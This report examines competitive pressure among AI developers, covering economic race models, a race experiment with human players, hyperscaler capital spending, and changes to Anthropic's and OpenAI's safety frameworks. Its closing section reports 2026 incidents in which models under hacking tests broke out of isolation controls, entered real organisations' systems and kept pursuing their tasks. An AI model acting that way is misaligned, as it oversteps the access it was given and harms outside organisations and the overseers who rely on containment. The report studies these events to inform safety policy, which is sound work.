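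The problem that arises depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. With L and δ both set to 1 and a first mover that keeps 75% of the market, a race to the bottom can occur when the chance that it is unsafe is between 50% and 60%. Between 60% and about 73%, companies may wait too long. Races driven by the fear of missing out can occur between about 53% and 73%, overlapping both of these ranges. Above 73%, nobody releases early, with or without competition.

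"Too early" and "too long" are judged here by the companies' combined profits. Choi and colleagues also calculate that a single company would release at the best time for society if its liability were D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an accident and C is what consumers gain from a safe product. With two companies, the same rule can align their combined profits with the public interest, but competition can still lead each to release too early.

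The results depend on a company being able to withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. Developers can't do this with open-weight models once people have downloaded them. If withdrawal were impossible, a company would gain nothing from learning about a flaw after release, so releasing early would be less attractive.

### The level of danger

In September 2026, after the heads of the leading companies had endorsed pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. They model two companies that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the companies' top speed.

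There is no danger while the more capable company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The danger depends on how far ahead of safety knowledge that company is. The companies can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would harm a racing company as much as the actual, changing rate does. In the table, α (alpha) measures how much a company's profits grow as its own capability increases, and β (beta) measures how much they shrink as its rival's capability increases.

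| Effective hazard | What companies can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

When both companies slow down, each loses the growth that its own extra capability would have brought (α) but avoids the harm from its rival's extra capability (β). When only the leader slows down, it still loses that growth, and its rival catches up. The leader therefore loses more by slowing down alone, so only a greater danger can justify doing so.

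In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so both racing and pacing are possible. By their formulas, each of two equal companies is worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But a leader is worth 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. The leader therefore keeps racing unless it expects its rival to slow down after catching up.

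In this model, companies keep racing when the danger is low compared with the growth in profits. They count only the profits they would lose in a disaster, so a danger that is low for them may be high for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies also counted the harm to society.

Pacing also has to start early enough. If the leader is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, waiting for that knowledge to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the leader keeps racing. Faster safety progress and more patient companies both make pacing easier, though in Gan's model racing companies responded to better safety methods by going faster.

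In *The Suicide Region*, Tan disagrees that high danger stops a race. Tan models competition between the United States and China, which are both speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. In the model, a catastrophe harms both countries equally whoever causes it, so that harm does not affect a country's choice between racing and holding back. The companies that race at an expected loss in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model are in a similar position.

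The disagreement is over whether one competitor can make everyone safer by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can, because its capability determines the danger. A company that believes its rivals would reach the same capability almost as soon has much less reason to hold back, however great it thinks the danger is.

### Hidden progress

A company may learn of a rival's advance only when the rival releases the model, and Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in their analysis. A company that breaks an understanding to pace can race unnoticed during the delay. If g is ½ and the delay is six months, it would gain a lead equal to three months of racing before its rival could respond.

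In the middle range of danger, companies can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough, though the limit is longer when racing is more dangerous. With the numbers from the earlier example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 on the model's time scale for a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09 for a constant hazard of 0.6. Companies cannot sustain pacing at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it however long the delay is if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

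Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. They name METR, which tests AI models, as a candidate. Their analysis probably understates the case for openness because it leaves out the danger a system can pose before release. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved an unreleased model.

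Openness can also increase risk-taking. In Armstrong's model, teams usually took more risk when they knew one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* helps explain why the effect of openness differs between models. Competitors that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. Public information makes a race safer overall unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead settles who wins. Armstrong's race is completely decisive, since the team with the highest score always wins. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also interact continuously and can punish each other for speeding up, which Armstrong's teams cannot do.

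### A race between two people

All these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

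The researchers matched participants in pairs and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

| Player's choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
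|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. On average, games lasted between nine and ten rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each. After every round, each player saw the other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

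Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The experiment's game is based on one used by Cimpeanu and colleagues. In their version, when the prize matters most and unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones, unsafe play spreads whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3s). The group would be better off playing safe whenever the risk is above 1 − 1/s. If s is 1.5, individual and collective interests conflict when the risk is between 33% and 78%. The experiment's three levels of risk lie below, inside and above this range, although its rules differ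 from theirs in several details. In theory, people should play more safely at 90% than at 60%.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose it 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

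The researchers added the 10% version after people did not behave as their model had predicted. Players in that version chose unsafe development 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two. But the researchers ran the versions at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players analyzed in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. After the researchers controlled for nationality, players' previous moves and other factors, the differences between the versions were no longer significant.

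The better-known findings come from exploratory analysis, which researchers do after seeing the data and which is more likely to pick up chance patterns. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the most detailed model, this raised the odds of an unsafe choice to about 1.8 times what they would otherwise have been (coefficient 0.607). A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development would then have a chance of about 65%.

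The table shows how this result and the effect of position vary with the statistical model. A figure above 1 means unsafe choices became more likely, and below 1 less likely. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

| Statistical model | Odds after a rival's unsafe move | Odds for each step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 2.37* | 1.11 |
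| Separate effects, plus first-round choice | 2.30* | 1.07 |
| Combined effects | 1.90* | 0.79 |
| Combined effects, plus first-round choice | 1.83* | 0.74* |
| Preregistered model | 1.33 | 0.75 |

In the models with combined effects, a player's response can depend on both players' last moves and on who was ahead. The figures for the rival's move apply to a player who had just played safe, and the figures for position apply when both players had just played safe.

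The response to a rival's move has the same direction in every model, but it is weakest in the preregistered one, where it falls just short of statistical significance. That model allows each pair to have its own general level of risk-taking. Some of the apparent response may therefore reflect differences between pairs, with both players in some pairs taking many risks throughout.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made unsafe choices significantly less likely in only one of the five models, and only when both players had just played safe. In the same model, the odds of another unsafe choice were slightly higher for each step ahead when a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival.

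This is surprising because the rules gave players who were behind a good reason to take risks. Unsafe development always earned them more points, and they faced a setback only if they caught up. A player with a safe lead risked a 100-point prize for a small gain.

Players who had chosen unsafe development in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this result was not significant in the most detailed model. Together, the factors explained little of the variation in people's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

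The researchers then built a model in which players always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy their rival's last move. The model reproduced the general pattern across the three levels of risk. But it fitted best when success had very little influence on which strategies spread and players often switched strategies at random, so this is only limited support for the idea that competition favors these strategies.

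### Other contests and real companies

Earlier research also suggests that a competitor's position affects how much risk they take. Fernández Domingos and Han reviewed experiments on tournaments and report that people often took more risk when they had little chance of winning, when risk improved their standing against others, or when the winner took more of the prize. But the results varied with the rules of the contest, the competitors' gender and whether they had won or lost before. Few of these experiments studied a repeated race in which risky moves both speed a player up and make a later setback more likely.

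The importance of winner-take-all prizes fits the economic models, and it may also explain why the maximum risk made so little difference in the new experiment. The rules made a small shortcut very profitable, whatever the maximum risk. If a player's rival plays safe in all ten rounds, a single unsafe move wins the player the full 100 points instead of 50, and even in the 90% version it brings only a 9% chance of a setback.

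The experiment suggests that, within a race, a rival's behavior predicts people's choices better than their own general attitude to risk does. It cannot show that competition makes people take more risk than they would alone, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology without a rival.

In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident with a frontier model could harm rivals and the public. The game therefore leaves out harm to others, which drives much of the danger in the economic models. Real companies might be more reckless than the players because others would bear part of the harm, or more careful because their staff would not want to hurt other people.

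Players could see exactly how much risk their rivals were taking, whereas AI companies see their competitors' releases but rarely the shortcuts behind them. A company could therefore respond to a release it wrongly believes was rushed, or miss a shortcut that a rival did take. More than two AI companies are also competing, and their decisions pass through managers, lawyers and investors. Each player, by contrast, decided alone, within two minutes, for a prize of £2.

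## Are AI companies spending faster because their rivals are?

Companies listed on a stock market have to report what they spend, so outsiders can see their spending even though they rarely see how a company tests its models. The main figure is capital expenditure, the money a company puts into assets that last for years. At Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle, most of it now goes to data centers and the chips inside them. Alphabet and Meta train advanced models of their own, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also rent capacity to other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

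Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Spending since 2023

The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by Charles Fitzgerald, or are calculated from its growth rates and the 2023 total in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). They include finance leases, through which companies acquire servers on credit. The plans for 2026 come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which collected them at the end of October.

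| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January they had planned to spend about $640 billion over the whole year.

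Microsoft is the only one of the four to have lowered its spending plan, from $190 billion in April to $170 billion in October, but it has not decided to build less. Most of the cut came from leases that moved into a category not counted as capital expenditure, according to the newsletter writer techstock01 in *Microsoft*. The rest came from suppliers delivering capacity late.

Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its figures don't fit the table. Oracle (2026) reported spending $10.7 billion in the year to November 2024 and $35.5 billion in the year after that. It expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027, according to Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?*

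Epoch AI calculated from the five companies' filings that their combined spending grew by 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025. In 2026, computing capacity may not have grown as fast as spending. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that companies' main complaint on earnings calls that spring was soaring component costs, which meant each dollar bought less than before.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars unless pacing limits it. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* similarly forecasts that large cloud companies will spend about $1.1 trillion and stay near that level until 2030.

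### Too little or too much

In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He said that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient but that the opportunity didn't allow it, and that Amazon could fund its plan. The same month, Meta acknowledged that its Muse model was very expensive to run. Meta expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to profit from it once revenue had grown.

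Jassy's remark fits either explanation of the spending. Amazon may be in a hurry because customers want the capacity now, or because they would buy it from someone else if Amazon made them wait. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described Meta's aim as having "industry-leading levels of compute", which requires the company to spend more whenever a rival does.

Competition also makes building too little a worse mistake than building too much. A company with spare capacity can postpone its next order and grow into what it has, although its chips lose value in the meantime. If it builds too little, it can't catch up quickly, because data centers take a long time to plan and build. By then its customers may have signed with a rival, whereas without rivals most of them would have to wait.

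### Rivalry or demand

If rivalry drives the spending, companies are likely to raise their plans after their rivals do and to build before they have customers for the capacity. Spending driven by ordinary demand is more likely to follow orders and revenue, with new capacity filling up quickly.

Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune that, within about ten days at the start of 2026, Meta announced spending of up to $135 billion, Alphabet nearly $185 billion and Amazon $200 billion, which was well above Wall Street's estimates. The timing is weak evidence of a bidding war, because these companies always publish their results at about the same time and can hardly have drawn up budgets of that size in a few days. They also sell to many of the same customers and buy similar components, so their plans could rise together even if they ignored one another.

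The companies' earlier responses to each other were slow and uneven. Microsoft, then OpenAI's close partner, raised its spending by 45% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut theirs that year, and Google took more than a year to speed up, even though it had declared an internal "Code Red". In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction and gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity while its rivals were accelerating. It told investors that its spending would grow more slowly, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. Fitzgerald, who describes the episode, finds it puzzling, but it shows that a large company can slow its expansion for a few months, at least while it has the money to speed up again.

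Oracle provides the best evidence for demand. Its *Annual Report* (2026) lists $638 billion of work that customers had ordered but Oracle had not yet delivered in May 2026, up from $138 billion a year earlier and more than nine times its annual revenue. Oracle says some customers had also helped cover the cost of building by prepaying for or supplying $75 billion of hardware by June. Morningstar reports that 97.5% of Oracle's AI chips were in use in the quarter to May, whereas a company building far ahead of demand would have more idle chips. It also reports that 92% of the chips whose contracts came up for renewal that quarter stayed with the same customer.

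But more than half of Oracle's order book comes from a single contract with OpenAI, according to Bank of America analysts cited by Parameter. If OpenAI orders computing power because it fears falling behind Anthropic or Google, rivalry is still driving the spending, even though Oracle is responding to a real order. The same could be true of Amazon and Google, which both supply Anthropic. We therefore can't tell from developers' orders whether rivalry or demand is responsible. Orders from businesses and consumers who use AI would be better evidence, but the companies' total order books don't separate these from developers' orders.

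Cloud companies also compete to appear the most in demand. After Oracle reported a jump in its contracts in September 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google "seemed eager to crow" about their own, as S&P Global (2025) put it.

Since 2021 the five companies' capital expenditure has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue, according to Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue*. At Amazon's cloud division, capital expenditure fell as a share of revenue until 2023 and then rose to over 75% in 2025. Spending would outpace revenue if companies were building ahead of demand, but this is also normal early in an expansion, because a company pays for a data center before earning anything from it. Total revenue is also a crude measure because it includes products such as search advertising and groceries.

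Meta fits the rivalry explanation best. It has no large cloud business, so it can't cite a backlog of customer orders as Oracle can, yet it plans to spend almost twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. Demand for its own products could still account for part of the increase. Meta said in January 2025 that most of that year's spending would go to its core business, according to Platformonomics (2025).

Demand seems to explain much of what the cloud companies build, and a good part of that demand probably comes from rivalry between AI developers. The figures don't show how much a company would have spent without rivals, so fast growth in spending does not by itself prove the overspending that Loury's model predicts.

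### Why slowing down gets more expensive

Until recently, most of these companies could pay for their data centers out of current income. Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash spending on property and equipment was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch expected Alphabet to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all spent more than they took in from July to September 2026. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European Commission fine and the cost of building up stocks of its own chips for sale.

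Companies cover the gap by borrowing or selling shares. Oracle issued $43 billion of bonds in the year to May 2026, some of them not due until 2066. Any company that slows down loses the income it would have earned. If it borrowed to buy its chips instead of using savings, it also still owes interest and may have to raise more money when its growth looks weaker.

Long contracts have a similar effect. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had agreed to future purchases worth $924 billion, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year, and to a further $152 billion in leases and other obligations. Meta's arrangement for its Louisiana data center project keeps the project off its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. Meta owns only 20% of the project, but has promised to pay for using it and to compensate the other investors if it doesn't renew the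 lease.

Chips also lose value whether or not anyone uses them. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. If nearly all of the $51.4 billion it spent that quarter was for infrastructure, that equipment cost about $33 billion and loses about $460 million in value each month.

A developer that postpones a training run can still use the chips to serve customers, which may bring in money sooner. Slowing down becomes a financial problem mainly if customers want only the newest model, or if the company has promised its lenders and shareholders growth that depends on a new model. Companies can also delay some purchases. Oracle, for example, told investors that it had some flexibility over when to spend.

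The effect of a stock-market listing is less clear. Once listed, Anthropic and OpenAI would be more exposed to reactions like the September fall in AI stocks, but investors also punish heavy spending. In June they reacted badly to Oracle's AI investments (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats*). On October 28 Oracle said that its capital expenditure would peak in the financial years 2027 and 2028, and that it would raise no more than another $20 billion by 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. Its shares rose by 10.7% that day (财联社, 2026, *甲骨文，大涨10%*). Oracle had kept its long-term revenue target, so investors were welcoming cheaper growth and might have reacted differently if Oracle had promised slower growth.

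### Financial risk and safety risk

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that then uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The Bank is concerned that such links help trouble in one part of the financial system spread to others.

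The Bank of England expected large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, and the Bank expected AI companies to need more financing in 2027. It said these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue.

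If that happened, shareholders and lenders would lose money first. The public could suffer too, through pension funds or more expensive credit, but unpaid debts would cause that harm even if every AI model worked safely. A safety failure, such as a model helping someone attack a hospital's computers, can happen at a company with no debt. The Bank treats the two dangers separately, though it warns that AI-related cyber risks are becoming a greater threat to the financial system.

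More spending does not necessarily make AI less safe, since safety research also needs computing power. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources raise the danger only when many developers are competing. A financial crash could slow the race by cutting off money for new data centers.

Debt can still affect safety by changing what a company's owners stand to lose. If a risky early release succeeds, shareholders keep the profit left after fixed interest payments, but lenders bear part of the loss if it ends in an accident that bankrupts the company. The more the company has borrowed, the more attractive this gamble is to shareholders. A company that needs cash to make its next debt payment also has a reason to release a model before testing is complete.

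## Have AI companies lowered their safeguards to keep up?

Outsiders learn about AI companies' safeguards mainly from the companies' policies, employees who talk to reporters, and accidents. A company can lower its standards by testing less, removing a protection it already uses, or weakening a promise about future models, and most of the public evidence is about such promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

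Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards a model needed weren't ready in time. The May 2025 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* called this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

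Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

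Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

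Anthropic did not cite any particular release by a rival. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its dispute with the Defense Department, under way at the time, was about how the government could use Claude, and work on the new policy had begun long before.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had pushed for it for about a year. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the main motive as correcting faults in the old design. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the policy's higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could have the required safeguards ready by then only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting use of its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been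 extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not that capable, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

This is unusually direct evidence, from someone inside a frontier developer, that the harm a company expects from stopping can affect how it assesses risk. It also suggests that the two explanations, faults in the design and competition, partly overlap. A pause would have hurt Anthropic so much largely because its rivals would have continued, and Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind would have treated that as an opportunity.

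Some of the reasons in Anthropic (2026), the company's announcement of the change, have less to do with rivals. Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous because quick tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but didn't show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. That problem would exist without competition, but a company in less of a hurry could have waited for the results.

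### How much Anthropic gave up

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it was already using. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its requirements in response to a competitor. In 2023 the footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency". A later version extended it to any case where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

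Many people had nevertheless understood the promise as binding. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that the policy was binding.

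The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The first two rows of the table apply to models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
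| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation in which the economic models predict the most danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the amount of care the leader can take without being overtaken is proportional to its lead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps the appendix on competitors.

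An earlier and smaller change may be better evidence about safeguards in use. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, which it calls ASL-3, for the first time. On May 14 it narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's stated reason was that the dangers in question did not depend on such theft. Karnofsky adds that stopping those insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. That time depended on how quickly Anthropic developed its next model, so the company's pace probably influenced its view of the standard, though neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky mentions a rival in explaining the change.

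Anthropic also showed caution that month. It activated the protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The protections included filters that sometimes block harmless requests, and a company that cared only about keeping up would have waited for proof of the risk before adding them.

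Anthropic's February 2026 revision has the clearest link to competition of all the cases, since the company gave competition as its reason. But Anthropic was responding to what it expected rivals to do, and it weakened a promise about future models while keeping its current protections. It also added regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

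### Clauses about careless rivals

The idea that a company may relax its rules when a rival is careless dates back to the beginning of safety frameworks. Karnofsky helped the testing organization METR develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and METR's proposal included an exception for this case. A company could continue if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

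OpenAI adopted a version of this exception on April 15, 2025. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company considers what to do if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" and concludes that "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
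- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

OpenAI did not say which competitor it had in mind, if any. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. METR's version would have required a company to admit that it was adding to the danger, whereas OpenAI can use its clause only after concluding that it isn't adding much. OpenAI makes that judgment itself, at a time when it has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

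The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards may achieve nothing once a dangerous capability is freely available. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from an unprotected AI model, a filter on another one stops few attackers. Polborn's model, in which the risk depends only on the least careful company, leads to the same conclusion. The argument fails when each new system adds its own danger. For example, an AI model that might escape its developer's control is an extra risk even if a rival's might escape too.

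OpenAI's clause requires it to stay stricter than the rival it is responding to, so the clause would not by itself produce the step-by-step race to the bottom in Armstrong's model. But if every careful company had such a clause, they could all lower their requirements to just above those of a single careless developer.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August 2026 account of how it was handling Astra, a model with possibly critical hacking abilities. The clause therefore shows that OpenAI expects competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but it does not show that OpenAI has weakened them in response.

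### OpenAI's "code red"

In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on key benchmarks. Qi reports that OpenAI moved resources from planned products to speed up its response.

Competition clearly caused this decision. The link to safety is much weaker, because in Qi's account the resources came from other products, not from testing. A company can assign more people to its main model and still test it as carefully as before. Checking whether OpenAI did so would require the testing dates of the models it released over the following months.

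Qi uses the episode to introduce an economic model of why companies might release too early. Two companies each have a product that improves with time, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market. Each would like to wait, but also wants to release just before the other. Suppose a product closes 63% of the remaining gap to its best possible quality every year, and a company discounts future profits at 10% a year. By Qi's formulas, a company without rivals would release after 2.4 years, at 91% of the best possible quality. If the first to release gets 60% of the market, competition brings the first release forward to about 0.7 years, at 51%.

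Even a modest advantage from being first can therefore greatly shorten development. But the model assumes that a product becomes safer as it gets better, so releasing it earlier always makes it less safe. With frontier AI, more development can also make a system more dangerous, so whether a delay improves safety depends partly on whether the developer uses the time for training or testing.

### Shorter tests and late safety documents

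In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions the reports of shorter reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, defended the company's approach as a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

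OpenAI gave a technical explanation in its framework that month. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence". Experts would still examine some questions in depth. A shorter test is not necessarily weaker if software can do in an afternoon what used to take a team several weeks. But automated tests are less likely to find a danger nobody has thought of, and the faster cadence is itself partly a response to competition.

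OpenAI also stopped using the framework to track persuasion risks, such as a model's ability to spread political disinformation. It said it would handle these risks through other rules, including limits on using its products for political campaigns. According to Fortune, this made a mandatory test voluntary.

AI companies have sometimes released models before their safety documents, or without them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, several weeks later. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, about three weeks before its safety document. On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety document, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day, the company promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier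 model release" and listed deep research as a past example of this practice.

A company may finish its tests and take longer to write them up, so a late document does not prove that the testing was late. But the delay means people use the model before outsiders can check the company's reasoning. Google and OpenAI were releasing competing models within weeks of each other at the time, so competition is a plausible cause of the delays, but neither company gave it as a reason. The best evidence for a link to competition is what unnamed sources told the Financial Times about OpenAI.

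### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several companies, including OpenAI according to TechSpot, found that models they were testing had entered the computer systems of real organizations. The incidents include the Hugging Face breach, one involving Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and four that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9. Google also confirmed that Gemini had entered companies' systems. Most of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability.

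Misconfiguration explains part of what happened, as with the contractor's mistake in Meta's case. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. By contrast, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and that the models got around controls meant to isolate them.

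The models' behavior also mattered. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and kept pursuing their tasks. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A configuration error gives a model the opportunity to do harm, but a better-behaved model might have stopped when it noticed something was wrong.

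It is harder to show that companies have neglected safeguards out of haste. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test that used tools. The model involved in the Hugging Face breach was not monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. For its more capable models, OpenAI then required monitoring of all training and evaluations that involve reinforcement learning or tests with tools. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models. It also said that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

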